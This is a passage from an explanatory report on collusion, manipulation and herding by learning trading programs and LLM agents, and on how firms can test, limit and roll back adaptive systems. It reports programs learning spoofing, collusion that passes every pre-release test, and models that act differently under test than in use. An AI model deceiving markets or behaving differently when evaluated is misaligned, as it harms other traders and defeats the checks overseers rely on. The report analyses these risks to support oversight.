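Both mechanisms harm the market in similar ways. Informed traders' information reaches the price through their orders. In the two-trader example, competition moves the price $8 toward the share's true value, leaving it $4 short, while restraint leaves it $6 short. In the simulations, more collusion likewise came with less informative prices, more mispricing and lower liquidity.

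The direct cost to other investors is smaller than their total losses. With little random trading, each program earned about 54 per round in the simulation's units, and the investors who ignore news lost about 108. These investors would have lost most of that money to competing traders too, because 54 is only about 10% more than the competitive profit. With heavy random trading, the investors who ignore news lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20.

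As of July 2025, Dou and colleagues were revising the paper for the *American Economic Review*.

### Market makers that stop undercutting

Market makers that learn can also charge too much, even when they can't punish each other for undercutting. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, had two Q-learning programs quote prices to a million customers in turn. Each customer wanted one share and bought at the lower price if it was low enough for her. The researchers designed the experiment to make tacit collusion impossible, but the programs still settled on prices well above the competitive level.

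The programs had stopped undercutting each other too soon. Suppose both charge 10 cents above cost and split the customers, so each earns an average of 5 cents per customer in the market. A program that undercuts by a cent wins every customer and earns 9 cents from each, a gain of 4 cents. Once the markup has fallen to 3 cents, undercutting raises the average only from 1.5 cents to 2. That gain is an eighth as large, so with the same random variation in profits, a program needs about 64 times as many trials to detect it, but by then the programs have almost stopped experimenting.

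Colliard and colleagues found that a market maker that let its program experiment for longer gained for a while, but its rival then learned to cut its price too, which left both worse off. So neither firm had much incentive to extend the experimentation. Adding more market makers brought prices closer to the competitive level, because each one then gained more by undercutting. Allowing smaller price steps could have the opposite effect, because it spread the same number of trials over more prices.

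The overcharging was worst where profits were most random. This pattern fits over-pruning among traders and suggests that random profits can weaken competition even when algorithms cannot monitor each other.

### Does it count as collusion if nobody punishes?

Dou and colleagues call both of their outcomes collusion, which they define by behaviour. The traders earn more than they would under competition, and each could gain in the short term by trading more aggressively at the others' expense. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that "collusion" means a secret agreement, and that the researchers themselves say there is none.

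Brown is right about the word's ordinary meaning, which matters for deciding whether anyone did wrong, but changing the word wouldn't make the prices more accurate. It is more useful to distinguish programs that punish cheating from programs that are bad at competing. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that over-pruning might not count as collusion as Calvano and colleagues use the term. Tran and Yu likewise require enforcement for collusion, and point out that the two cases need different remedies. Better learning may fix the problem if programs are bad at competing, but it could make the problem worse if they have learned to punish.

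Tran and Yu test for enforcement by copying a running market and forcing one agent to cheat in the copy. Both versions use the same random draws, so any difference in the rival's behaviour comes almost entirely from the cheating. They compare the rival's response with what an honest competitor would do, because a seller that maximises only its current profit also lowers its price somewhat when a rival does.

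Q-learning traders did not meet this test for collusion. In a market with moderate noise, they moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading, but the rival never reacted to cheating, and cheating was profitable. A program that optimized only for the current round, and so couldn't have been deterred by future punishment, traded even less. With little noise, the rival did react, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable.

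This doesn't contradict Dou and colleagues, because their price triggers need many investors who ignore news, and Tran and Yu's market has none. But it means low noise isn't enough for price triggers to work, so a regulator would also need to know who else is trading.

### Punishment between selling programs

The best evidence that more advanced trading programs can punish comes from Koulouris and Campajola, who trained ten pairs of programs in which each program sells 100 units over ten periods. In every pair, both programs had lower costs than in the competitive equilibrium, but higher costs than if both had sold evenly over time.

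The researchers trained a new program against the pair's usual selling schedule to find a profitable way to cheat. They then forced one of the original programs to make the new program's first trade and let it choose its own trades afterwards. The other program responded by selling more in periods 2 to 5 and less later. This lowered the price while the program that cheated still had units to sell. In all 10,000 paired tests, that program lost more from this response than it had gained by cheating.

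The response cost the punishing program almost nothing on average. But similar schedules would have earned it more while hurting the cheater less, so the punishing program wasn't simply choosing its most profitable response.

The simulated price had almost no random movement, which makes this evidence hard to apply to real markets. The punisher changed its trades by an average of no more than about a tenth of a unit per period, in a sale of 100 units. In an ordinary market, random price movements would hide a response that small, and probably the cheating that triggered it. Koulouris and Campajola also tested only one kind of cheating and two programs.

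They report that trades resembling the cheat became more common during training, peaked at around the 18,000th sale and then declined. They interpret the decline as successful deterrence. But the training procedure also steadily reduced the random variation in the programs' trades, so unusual first trades would have become rarer anyway.

### What LLM agents learn from their rivals

Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train small LLMs to set prices, and what the models learned depended heavily on the rival they trained against. An agent trained against copies of itself learned to add a fixed markup to its costs and ignore its rival, and its prices ended up close to competitive levels.

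One group of agents trained against a rival that always copied the agent's last price. They learned to keep prices high, because the rival would copy any cut and reduce their profit. Another group trained against a rival that often undercut them, and most of these agents learned to match the cuts. When the researchers paired an agent from either group with a copy of itself, the results were almost identical, with both pairs charging about twice their costs and earning about 1.5 times the competitive profit.

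The pairs responded differently when one agent was forced to cut its price by 10%. In the first pair, the rival ignored the cut, and the agent that made it gained 0.39 of a round's competitive profit. In the second, the rival matched the cut in full, and the agent that made it lost 0.18. A regulator who saw only prices and profits couldn't have distinguished the two pairs. The enforcement was fragile, since it appeared in four of nine training runs, and in those pairs cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

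Trading gave an even clearer example of an accidental cartel. In self-play, one small model learned to order exactly the number that its prompt gave as the asset's value. Tran and Yu show how such a rule would score on an index where 0 means competition and 1 means a cartel. For two traders who each order *b* times the asset's value,

$$\text{index} = 4\left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,b}{s}\right)$$

where *s* is the amount of random trading relative to how much the asset's value varies. With *b* = 1, the index is 0 when *s* is about 1.4 and 1.17 when *s* is 2. The same rule therefore looks perfectly competitive in one market and more restrained than a cartel in another. The model also traded the same way when it had no rival at all.

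LLMs that the researchers prompted but didn't train for the task mostly didn't collude. As traders, they earned no more than the competitive profit, and none punished cheating unless told to. GPT-5.5 traded close to the competitive level. When setting prices, only GPT-5.2 retaliated against price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Other models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated, so an agent's notes are poor evidence of what it will do.

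These results cover small trained models and a few larger ones in markets with two firms. Models with longer memories or more training might collude more. Still, the results are a good reason not to call LLM agents collusive just because their prices are high.

### Learning rules that avoid collusion

Some ways of learning provably lead to competition. Nisan and Zerah study agents that learn to avoid any action that has almost always done worse than a single other action. They prove that if every agent in a game learns this way, they almost stop using strategies that a simple process of elimination would remove.

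In the two-trader example, an order above 6 earns less than an order of 6 whatever the other trader does, so both traders learn to avoid orders above 6. If neither buys more than 6, an order of 3 always earns more than any smaller one. If neither buys less than 3, an order of 4.5 earns more than any larger one. If neither buys more than 4.5, an order of 3.75 earns more than any smaller one, which rules out the cartel's order of 3. Repeating this leaves only orders close to 4, the competitive amount.

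Nisan and Zerah prove a similar result for the type of pricing game that Calvano and colleagues used. Several standard learning methods meet their condition, which still allows a program to remember past prices. They also show that good average performance alone doesn't rule out collusion, by constructing colluding agents that do about as well over time as if they had always used their single best action.

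Nisan and Zerah's proof doesn't cover programs that plan ahead. They consider this the main limitation of their result, because agents able to delay a reward can still collude. Q-learning counts the value of future situations, so it can learn to give up $2.25 now to avoid lower profits later. Koulouris and Campajola's programs also learn from the result of an entire sale, so they can take account of how a rival reacts.

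In trading, noise creates another gap in the guarantee. If the other trader buys 3 and random orders typically move the price by $15, an order of 4 beats an order of 3 in only about 55% of rounds. The order of 3 hasn't "almost always" done worse, so an agent could keep using it and still satisfy the condition. Methods that compare average results might still learn to compete, but this broad guarantee wouldn't ensure it.

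### Manipulating prices together

Colluding traders profit by moving the price too little, whereas manipulators move it too far. Goldstein describes a second project with Dou and Ji in which the programs use "coupled" Q-learning, which helps them anticipate how events will develop. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) calls this planning the core technology behind AI agents that pursue long-term objectives.

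The simulated market includes momentum traders, who buy because the price has been rising. When an asset's true value increases, the programs buy together and push the price above that value. The momentum traders then buy too, and the programs sell to them as the price falls back. Suppose the true value rises from $50 to $51. If the programs buy 1,000 shares at an average of $50.80 and sell them at an average of $51.50, they make $700, largely at the momentum traders' expense.

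In conference slides, Goldstein (2026) compares the pattern to a bubble followed by a crash. The programs learned it without communicating, and the simpler Q-learning programs in the same market didn't produce it. This suggests that giving trading programs more foresight could make prices less stable. The effect depends on having momentum traders to exploit, though, and real ones might learn to stop following.

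Spoofing is a form of manipulation that a single program can learn. A spoofer misleads other traders by placing orders that it plans to cancel. To buy at a lower price, it might offer 10,000 shares for sale just above the current price. Other traders take this as a sign that the price will fall, and some lower their own offers. The spoofer buys from them and cancels the large order.

A program can learn to spoof without any concept of deception if it can place and cancel orders, is rewarded for profit, and trades with others who react to the order book. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) found that a program rewarded only for profit learned to spoof in a simulated market. When Byrd added a spoofing detector to its reward, the program spoofed less and remained profitable. *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) modelled a learning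 market maker and found that it manipulated the order book more often as it became more willing to risk holding a large inventory.

Learned spoofing seems easier to reproduce in a real market than learned collusion, because it doesn't need a second program to learn a matching strategy. To detect it, an exchange can search its own records for large orders cancelled just after a trade on the other side. Whether such trading is illegal may depend on intent, which is hard to establish for a program.

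### Would it happen in a real market?

Goldstein argues that laboratory results are quite credible for real markets because AI agents, unlike people, have no information about whether they are in an experiment. Being watched by researchers won't make a Q-learning program behave better, which avoids a common problem with experiments on people.

But an experiment can also mislead because its market is unrealistic. In Dou and colleagues' own experiments, the amount of random trading determined whether the programs punished each other or merely avoided large orders. Removing one input, the previous price, eliminated the collusion in their low-noise market. Goldstein's argument is weaker still for LLM agents. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, which shouldn't affect how competitive a market is, pricing became more or less competitive in six of the seven prompted setups they tested.

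Training time is another obstacle. Dou and colleagues' programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one decision per second during US trading hours, that would take about 3 to 8,500 years, and the market would change many times before the programs finished. Neural networks can learn with less training, but Koulouris and Campajola's still needed 40,000 sales.

Firms can avoid the delay by training in a simulator, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do, but this could make collusion harder. The colluding traders in these experiments mostly learned together in the same market, whereas two competing funds would train separately, each against rivals it had invented. Tran and Yu's agents learned very different habits from different training rivals, so two separately trained programs might not respond to each other's restraint or punish in compatible ways. The risk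 of collusion is greater if competing firms buy the same software, because each program may then meet a copy of the rival it trained with.

Evidence from real markets is scarce. The best-known study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020), examined German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The researchers couldn't see which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set prices, such as more frequent adjustments and faster reactions to rivals. In areas with two stations, profit margins rose by about 28% when both seemed to have adopted the software, but didn't change when only one had. The increase took about a year to appear, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other.

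Compared with a simulation, this is better evidence that algorithms can weaken competition in practice, but it doesn't show what the software had learned. It could have followed a fixed rule to match the nearest rival's price, which would also discourage price cuts. German petrol stations also compete in conditions that favour collusion. They have few local rivals and can see each other's prices almost immediately, whereas traders have to guess at each other's orders.

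Colliard and colleagues cite an earlier study of Canadian shares, in which liquidity kept improving as more high-frequency market makers entered. Standard theory predicts that two market makers are enough for full competition, but the learning programs that Colliard and colleagues tested needed more. Ordinary differences between firms could also explain the Canadian result.

In their simulations, the learning market makers quickly raised their prices when trading with informed customers became riskier, but left them unchanged when it became safer. A program switches prices when falling profits lower its estimate of what its current price earns, but rising profits don't trigger a switch. Researchers could look for this pattern in quotes from real exchanges as a more specific sign of learning, though it wouldn't be proof, since prices in many ordinary markets also rise faster than they fall.

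## What happens when many adaptive systems meet in one market?

Trading systems can cause a crash together even if each one does what its designers wanted. Selling after a loss, for example, is a sensible way for one fund to limit its risk. But if a hundred funds hold the same shares and follow the same rule, each fund's sales cause losses for the others, and those losses trigger more selling.

Suppose a 1% fall in price leads funds to sell enough to lower the price by another *k*%, which leads to more selling, and so on. The total fall, in percent, is

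$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

If *k* is 0.5, the price falls by 2% in total. If *k* is 0.9, it falls by 10%, and if *k* is 1 or more, the selling doesn't die out by itself.

Suppose *k* is 0.9 when every fund sells after a fall. If a fifth of the funds buy instead, with equal force, *k* drops to 0.54 and the total fall shrinks from 10% to about 2.2%. A few funds that use a different model can therefore make a market-wide fall much smaller, but this protection disappears if they switch to the popular model.

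Funds that use different models can also make the same mistake if they train those models on the same data. Say ten funds each estimate what a share is worth, and each is typically wrong by $1. If their errors are independent, the average of the ten estimates is typically wrong by about 32 cents. If shared data gives the errors a correlation of 0.5, this rises to about 74 cents.

The speed of selling limits who can step in to buy. With *k* at 0.9, the price has fallen by almost 9% after 20 rounds of selling. Other investors have weeks to notice that the shares are cheap if each round takes a day, but only 20 seconds if each round takes a second.

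None of this requires any system to learn, and the two best-known episodes probably didn't depend on learning.

### The quant losses of August 2007

In 2007, many hedge funds used statistical models to buy shares that looked cheap and bet against shares that looked expensive. The models often picked the same shares, and the funds borrowed heavily to increase their returns. From 7 to 9 August, many of these funds lost large amounts, although the US stock market rose on the first two of those days.

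The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed the episode with a simple strategy that bought recent losers and bet against recent winners. It lost about 6.9% over the three days and gained 5.9% on the fourth. They think at least one large fund sold a similar portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Those sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and some of those funds sold too. Khandani and Lo had to infer this from prices because funds keep their positions secret.

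A fund whose borrowing multiplied these returns by four would have lost about 27% of its capital by Thursday night. It would have regained about 24 percentage points on Friday if it had kept all its positions, but only about 12 if it had sold half of them on Thursday, and those sales would have added to other funds' losses. But funds didn't know on Thursday that prices would recover, and their lenders might not have let them wait.

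### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts. They didn't want to hold many, so they soon began to sell them, often to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

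US share indices, already down about 4% that day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The recovery began after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. The exchange's owner disputed how much the large sale had mattered, and US authorities later accused a trader in London of adding to the fall by spoofing.

| | August 2007 | May 2010 | What learning could add |
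|---|---|---|---|
| **Similarity** | Funds held many of the same shares | High-frequency traders all kept small inventories | Separate systems could arrive at the same strategy without anyone copying it |
| **Response to others' trades** | Losses made funds sell | Higher volume made the program sell faster | Systems could learn responses that nobody has reviewed |
| **Speed** | Days | Minutes | Many systems could change strategy during the same crash |

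Fixed rules could have produced everything in the two middle columns. To find out whether learning alone can start a run, researchers have to build a market where investors have no good reason to sell.

### An experiment with thirty investors

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, built such a market around a mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Twenty of them never redeem, and the other 30 decide at the same time whether to take $1 now or stay. The fund's assets are hard to sell quickly, so it has to use up $1.25 of assets for every $1 it pays out. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays receives

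$$\frac{50-1.25W}{50-W}\times 2\theta$$

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. The experiment used 25 values of θ from 0.4 to 1.

If nobody else redeems, staying pays 2θ, which is more than $1 whenever θ is above 0.5. If the other 29 redeem, staying pays about 1.31θ, which is more than $1 only when θ is above about 0.76. Investors should therefore all redeem when θ is below 0.5 and all stay when it is above 0.76. Between those values, an investor should do whatever it expects the others to do, so there are two Nash equilibria, one where all 30 stay and one where all 30 redeem.

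Each Q-learning investor had its own table and a learning rate of 0.1. The investors trained in 25 separate rounds of 500,000 decisions, exploring less as each round went on. In the simplest version of the game, they behaved as theory predicts when the fund was weak or strong. In the middle range, they all switched from redeeming to staying at the same value of θ.

The researchers then added default risk. In this version, θ is the chance that the fund's investments pay off, and if they don't, everyone who stayed gets nothing. The average payoffs are the same as before, so an investor who cares only about the average should make the same choices. But as described earlier, the Q-learning investors in this version all redeemed, even when the fund was strong.

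The hot stove effect explains why one learner might give up on staying after a few defaults, and the payoffs suggest why the others would follow. When θ is 0.9 and everyone stays, staying is worth $1.80 on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, an investor whose estimate is correct must see six defaults in a row before taking $1 looks better. The chance that the next six outcomes are all defaults is one in a million. If the other 29 have redeemed, staying is worth only about $1.18. Two defaults in a row are then enough, and the chance of that is one in 100. So each investor that redeems makes the rest more likely to redeem.

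### Why this isn't collusion

Collusion benefits the traders who take part, but here the investors hurt themselves by redeeming. When θ is 0.9 and all 30 redeem, each gets $1 instead of an average of $1.80. The 20 who never redeem also lose, as their average falls from $1.80 to about $1.13. Anand and colleagues call this a "lose-lose" outcome.

It also persists without any threat of punishment. A redeeming investor would earn $1.18 on average if it alone switched to staying, but it keeps redeeming because its estimate of the payoff from staying is wrong and it rarely tests that estimate. The owner of such an investor would want to fix it, whereas the owner of a colluding program may want to leave the program as it is.

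### How the LLM investors behaved

The researchers also ran the game with DeepSeek's R1-0528, a language model that writes out its reasoning. Each investor was a separate copy of the model with the same instructions, including the payoff formula. The researchers set the model's randomness to zero and ran the experiment three times.

With or without default risk, these investors redeemed when the fund was weak and stayed when it was strong. In between, some redeemed and some stayed. The researchers had another LLM read the investors' reasoning and found that the investors disagreed about what the others would do. As θ rose, more of them expected the others to stay.

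In another version, each investor received a private signal, a slightly inaccurate reading of θ, instead of the true value. An investor who receives a low signal has reason to expect redemptions, because others have probably received low signals too. For this version, theory predicts a single cutoff, about 0.57 with these payoffs, and the LLM investors' choices came close to this pattern.

Private signals made the LLM investors more predictable, but that doesn't always make the fund safer. When θ is between 0.5 and 0.57, most of them should redeem, even though they would all earn more if everyone stayed. The signals didn't help the Q-learning investors. Their different signals led them to make different choices, which lowered the payoff from staying. As a result, some kept redeeming even without default risk, when everyone would have done better by staying.

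The outcome depends on how easily the fund can sell its assets, as well as on its investors. If the fund must use up $1.05 of assets to pay out $1, the range where expectations decide the outcome runs from 0.50 to 0.54. At $1.35, it runs from 0.50 to 0.97. Inefficient redemptions by LLM investors rose steadily as the assets became harder to sell, which is what theory predicts.

The experiment is good evidence that a learning method can create a run that the fund's condition doesn't justify. It is weaker evidence about how real investors' software would behave, because it used one simple learning algorithm and one LLM, and the LLM received an exact payoff formula that no real investor has. The game also has no market price, so nobody can buy the fund's assets cheaply and stop the run.

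### Do agents that share a language model trade alike?

In the redemption experiment, thirty copies of one model with the same instructions agreed when the answer was clear and split when it depended on guesses about the others. This suggests that sharing a model doesn't guarantee herding. But if news clearly favored selling, every copy could still sell at once, just when the market most needed buyers.

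Different instructions can also produce different opinions. Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), cited by Anand and colleagues, gave LLM investors different personas and asked them about company news. The more the LLM investors disagreed, the more unusual the volume of real trading in the company's shares tended to be. This suggests that the LLM investors' disagreements partly resembled those of real investors.

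*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) places LLM agents in simulations of bank runs, lenders deciding whether to renew a loan, and crowdfunding, where each agent's actions change the conditions the others face. The simulations showed substantial fragility even though nobody had told the agents to destabilise anything. The DeepSeek investors' calm behaviour toward a strong fund may therefore not carry over to situations that develop over time.

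Agents built on different models can trade very differently. In the Alpha Arena contest, Qwen made about nine times as many trades as Grok under the same instructions. But the software around the model can make agents behave more alike. The agents that Barton and colleagues studied favoured assets on a list of recent winners that they were shown. If thousands of agents are shown the same list, they may buy the same assets even if they use different models.

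Central banks are preparing a more direct test. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) has LLM agents manage portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow written rules. The Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are partners. BIS says it aims to identify what makes agents act alike, whether they amplify stress, and which interventions change their behaviour. The project's page, last updated in June 2026, lists it as ongoing and gives no results.

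### What central bankers are worried about

In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, illustrates the concern with two imaginary trading programs. The first, Val, trades when an asset's price differs from its estimated value. Val does well, so investors move money to programs like it and human traders leave the market. Firms settle on the best design, and nobody has much incentive to pay for an alternative. As more money goes into the same trades, firms have to borrow more to keep up their returns.

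Hall thinks prices would be more accurate in normal times, but a shock could hit every program at once. He compares this with the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund run by famous economists and mathematicians, after Russia's financial crisis in 1998. The US Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

Hall's other program, Flo, predicts what other traders will do. It might learn that it earns most when markets are unstable, and then make shocks worse on purpose. In the 2007 and 2010 episodes, by contrast, the instability was a side effect.

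Hall presented all this as a thought experiment and said he wasn't seeing it in the market. In October 2025, he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Hall's warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

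Breeden made a similar argument in June 2026, saying that agents could amplify volatility if they respond alike to the same prompts or triggers, especially if their objectives have drifted. Possible remedies include market-wide controls on trading and giving agents objectives that take account of public policy. But she said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. In April, she had told Parliament in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) that firms weren't yet using advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, though this could change rapidly.

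Similar risks could arise outside trading. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a speech that customers' AI agents could speed up bank runs. Suppose agents control $1 billion of a bank's deposits, and each will move its owner's savings if the bank looks unsafe. After a worrying news story, they could withdraw the whole $1 billion within minutes. Each agent would have served its owner well. This fits the Financial Policy Committee's view, reported by Business Quarter, that harm could arise even when individual systems work as intended.

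### Why the market might cope

Hall acknowledges that a market of AI traders could be as diverse as today's, since the programs might learn from different data, use different settings and aim for profits over different periods. He also thinks new models could make the market more resilient at first and less so later. He expects the models to become too similar eventually, but he calls this an intuition.

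Real firms are also some way from using programs like Val. Hall cites a survey by the Dutch regulator, AFM, of firms that trade with their own money. The firms used machine learning widely, but mostly in simple forms such as linear regression, with recent trends, volatility and the order book as inputs. That makes sudden, inexplicable behaviour less likely, though simple models with the same inputs could also trade alike.

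Investors also have different constraints. A pension fund that hasn't borrowed and won't need its money for 20 years can buy when an indebted hedge fund has to sell. A buyer who took the other side of the quant funds' trades on 9 August 2007 could have made a large profit the next day. An adaptive system could learn to look for these opportunities, and even a few buyers can greatly reduce how far prices fall.

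But a system that has learned to buy after small falls may keep buying in a fall that doesn't stop, so its owner has to be willing and able to bear the losses. The Canadian study found that liquidity improved as more high-frequency market makers entered, but ordinary trading days reveal little about what these firms would do in a crash. In May 2010, many automated traders stopped trading when prices moved too quickly, as their owners had intended. So few offers to buy remained that some shares briefly traded for a cent. A learning system rewarded only for profit might do the same, because it loses nothing while it stays out of the market.

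## How can a system that rewrites itself be tested, approved and stopped?

When a firm approves an adaptive strategy, it approves the version it tested, but a different version may be trading a month later. KVR Murty asks how anyone can approve a strategy that rewrites itself. A partial answer is for the firm to approve limits on what the system does and how far it changes, and to have separate software enforce them.

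### Approving limits instead of a strategy

For the pension fund's selling program, the approved limits might look like this:

| Type of limit | Example | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Sell only, at most 1,500 shares a minute | Software rejects the order |
| Position | At most 40,000 shares behind an even schedule | A TWAP program finishes the sale |
| Loss | At most $100,000 worse than the day's average price | A TWAP program finishes the sale and staff get an alert |
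| Change in policy | At most 0.15 from the approved version, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Learning stops until someone reviews the new policy |
| Return to the approved version | Two breaches of other limits in a week | Software reloads the approved version |

To measure how far the policy has moved, the firm can save *N* typical situations and compare what the two versions would do in each:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\left|\,p_{\text{now}}(a\mid s)-p_{\text{approved}}(a\mid s)\,\right|$$

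Here *p*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that a version chooses action *a* in situation *s*. Suppose that at 2 p.m., with 80,000 shares left to sell, the approved version sells 500 shares with probability 20%, 1,000 with probability 70% and 1,400 with probability 10%. If the current version's probabilities for the same amounts are 20%, 50% and 30%, that situation contributes 0.2.

Each new version has to be compared with the approved one, because comparing it with yesterday's would miss slow change. Koulouris and Campajola's training method discourages any update that changes an action's probability by more than about a tenth, but ten updates in a row, each raising it by a tenth, could take a probability from 10% to 26%. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank supervisor, tells firms in *PS6/23* (2023) to manage the risk that small recalibrations add up to a material change that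 nobody has tested. KPMG (2023) explains that firms should assess the sum of these changes over a long enough period. Some firms had objected that automatically recalculating test results would take too much computing for certain models, including trading algorithms. Checking a thousand saved situations takes much less computing, though it can miss a change in how the system acts in a situation that nobody saved.

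A policy can also start losing money without changing, if the market changes, so the firm needs limits on results too. These are hard to set. Suppose a healthy strategy earns an average of $1,000 a day, a broken one loses an average of $4,000, and the daily results of both have a standard deviation of $5,000. If results follow a bell curve, stopping after any daily loss of $10,000 would interrupt the healthy strategy three or four times a year. It would stop the broken one after about nine days on average, with a loss of about $35,000. With a limit of $15,000, false alarms would fall to about one every six years, but the broken strategy would run for 72 days on average and lose about $290,000.

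Firms should generally choose such thresholds before they see the results, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. A firm that chooses a threshold afterwards can easily set it to suit a strategy it already likes.

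Limits on past losses don't help with a program that has learned to sell crash insurance, so the firm also has to limit how much the program's positions would lose in a hypothetical crash. A maximum order size wouldn't stop collusion between traders who profit by ordering less.

### Taking one update from test data to full use

Suppose a broker handles 200 large sales a day with version 12 of a learned policy. Version 13, trained on another month of results, seems to save 1 basis point per sale. The broker can release the new version in steps.

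| Step | Failures it can catch | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test on held-out data | Overfitting and many coding errors | Price impact, rivals' reactions, events missing from the data |
| Run beside the old version without trading | Late or missing live data, forbidden orders | Price impact, rivals' reactions |
| Give it a small share of live sales | Large losses from price impact or faulty connections | Small losses, rare crashes, problems that need full scale |
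| Use it for all sales | Problems of scale, gradual decline | Misconduct that raises profit |

The broker first replays 4,000 recent sales that neither version learned from. Both versions are tested on the same prices, so the difference between their costs varies much less than either cost does. If that difference typically varies by 10 basis points from sale to sale, its average is accurate to within about 0.3 basis points, so a saving of 1 basis point is easy to detect.

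At around this stage, an international bank described in the FSB's draft postponed a new machine-learning model for trading and kept its existing model, which used no AI. The new model didn't consistently beat the old one and was less convincing on stability. Its training data also didn't represent the data it would be used on.

If version 13 passes, it receives live prices and records the orders it would send, while version 12 does the trading. The software has to track a simulated holding for version 13, because the two versions would soon have different numbers of shares left. This step is a good way to expose a backtest that accidentally used future prices, because those prices aren't available in a live test.

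The broker then gives version 13 a random 5% of sales, or ten a day. Its orders now move real prices, but the two versions no longer handle the same sales, so chance affects the comparison much more. If the cost of a sale typically varies by 50 basis points, the broker can measure the difference between the versions only to within about 7 basis points after a month, or 200 sales. Confirming a saving of 1 basis point would take about 10,000 sales, or four years. This step can therefore catch a serious failure, but the evidence for a small improvement has to come from the earlier tests.

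Changes to payment routing are much easier to test. A shop that takes ten payments a second and sends 5% of them through a new router can detect a change of half a percentage point in a 90% success rate in about eight hours. A lender that gives a new model even a large share of its live loan decisions learns little until borrowers have had time to default.

Moving from a small share of sales to full use can create new problems. If 200 sales all follow version 13, many of them may speed up at the same moment and push the price down. Other traders also have more chances to learn version 13's pattern. The FSB's draft suggests that the staff who monitor a system after release should not be those who built it.

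This process takes months, so a system that updates every minute can't go through it for every version. The broker can collect the changes and release them in batches, which gives up some speed. Or it can test the learning procedure by starting from the same version 100 times, letting it learn in 100 different simulated months, and recording how far each copy moves and how much it loses. If none of the 100 breaches a limit, the true rate of breaches could still be as high as 3%, so the limits would have to contain whatever the tests missed.

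### Going back to an earlier version

Rolling back a system to an earlier version is easy to get wrong. When Knight Capital's staff removed the new code from seven healthy servers, they spread the fault to those servers too. A firm should therefore practise rollbacks before it needs one.

The saved copy of an adaptive system must contain everything that shapes its behaviour, including the weights, the learning settings and, for an LLM agent, its instructions and notes. If staff restore an agent's old instructions but leave last month's notes in place, the agent may keep behaving as it did before the restoration. When Menon and colleagues gave models the record of an agent that had drifted, some continued its drifted behaviour.

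The restored version should stay frozen until staff understand what went wrong, or it may learn the same behaviour again. It may also be out of date. If the broker saved it before a sharp rise in volatility, a simple TWAP rule may be safer for a few days. Rollback doesn't undo trades, so the firm still has to deal with any positions the failed version left behind.

### Why collusion passes every test

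A program that has learned to collude could go through all these steps and look better at the end. In a replay, its rivals' recorded orders don't respond to it, and while it runs without trading, its rivals can't notice it, so neither step shows how they would react. Once it trades, collusion shows up as the higher profit the broker hoped for.

Tran and Yu's test avoids this problem by copying a running market and forcing one agent to cheat in the copy. A firm could use it before release, with simulated rivals. But the result depends heavily on those rivals, and a program that competes with them may still collude with a real one. An exchange sees both firms' orders, but it doesn't have their software and can't rerun the market with one order changed.

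Tests of LLM agents can also mislead because an agent may behave differently in a test than in use. In her June speech, Breeden cited evidence that some models do this.

### Which rules already apply

EU Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to test an algorithm before its first use and before any "substantial update". The tests must run in an environment separate from live trading, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the algorithm's release. Before release, the firm must set limits on the algorithm's positions, the price, value and number of its orders, and the number of instruments it trades and venues it uses. The firm must review its systems every year and test that they can handle twice the peak traffic of the previous six months. It must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of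 its outstanding orders.

These rules suit adaptive systems fairly well, because limits on orders and positions work however the policy changes. Their weakness is that they require a firm to test again after a "substantial update" but don't define the term. If a policy adjusts itself every minute, no single step is substantial, so a firm could argue that it never has to test again.

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken or duplicated. The case against Knight was the SEC's first under this rule. The rule would apply the same way if a learned policy had sent Knight's orders, but a strategy that drifts while sending ordinary orders wouldn't trigger the controls.

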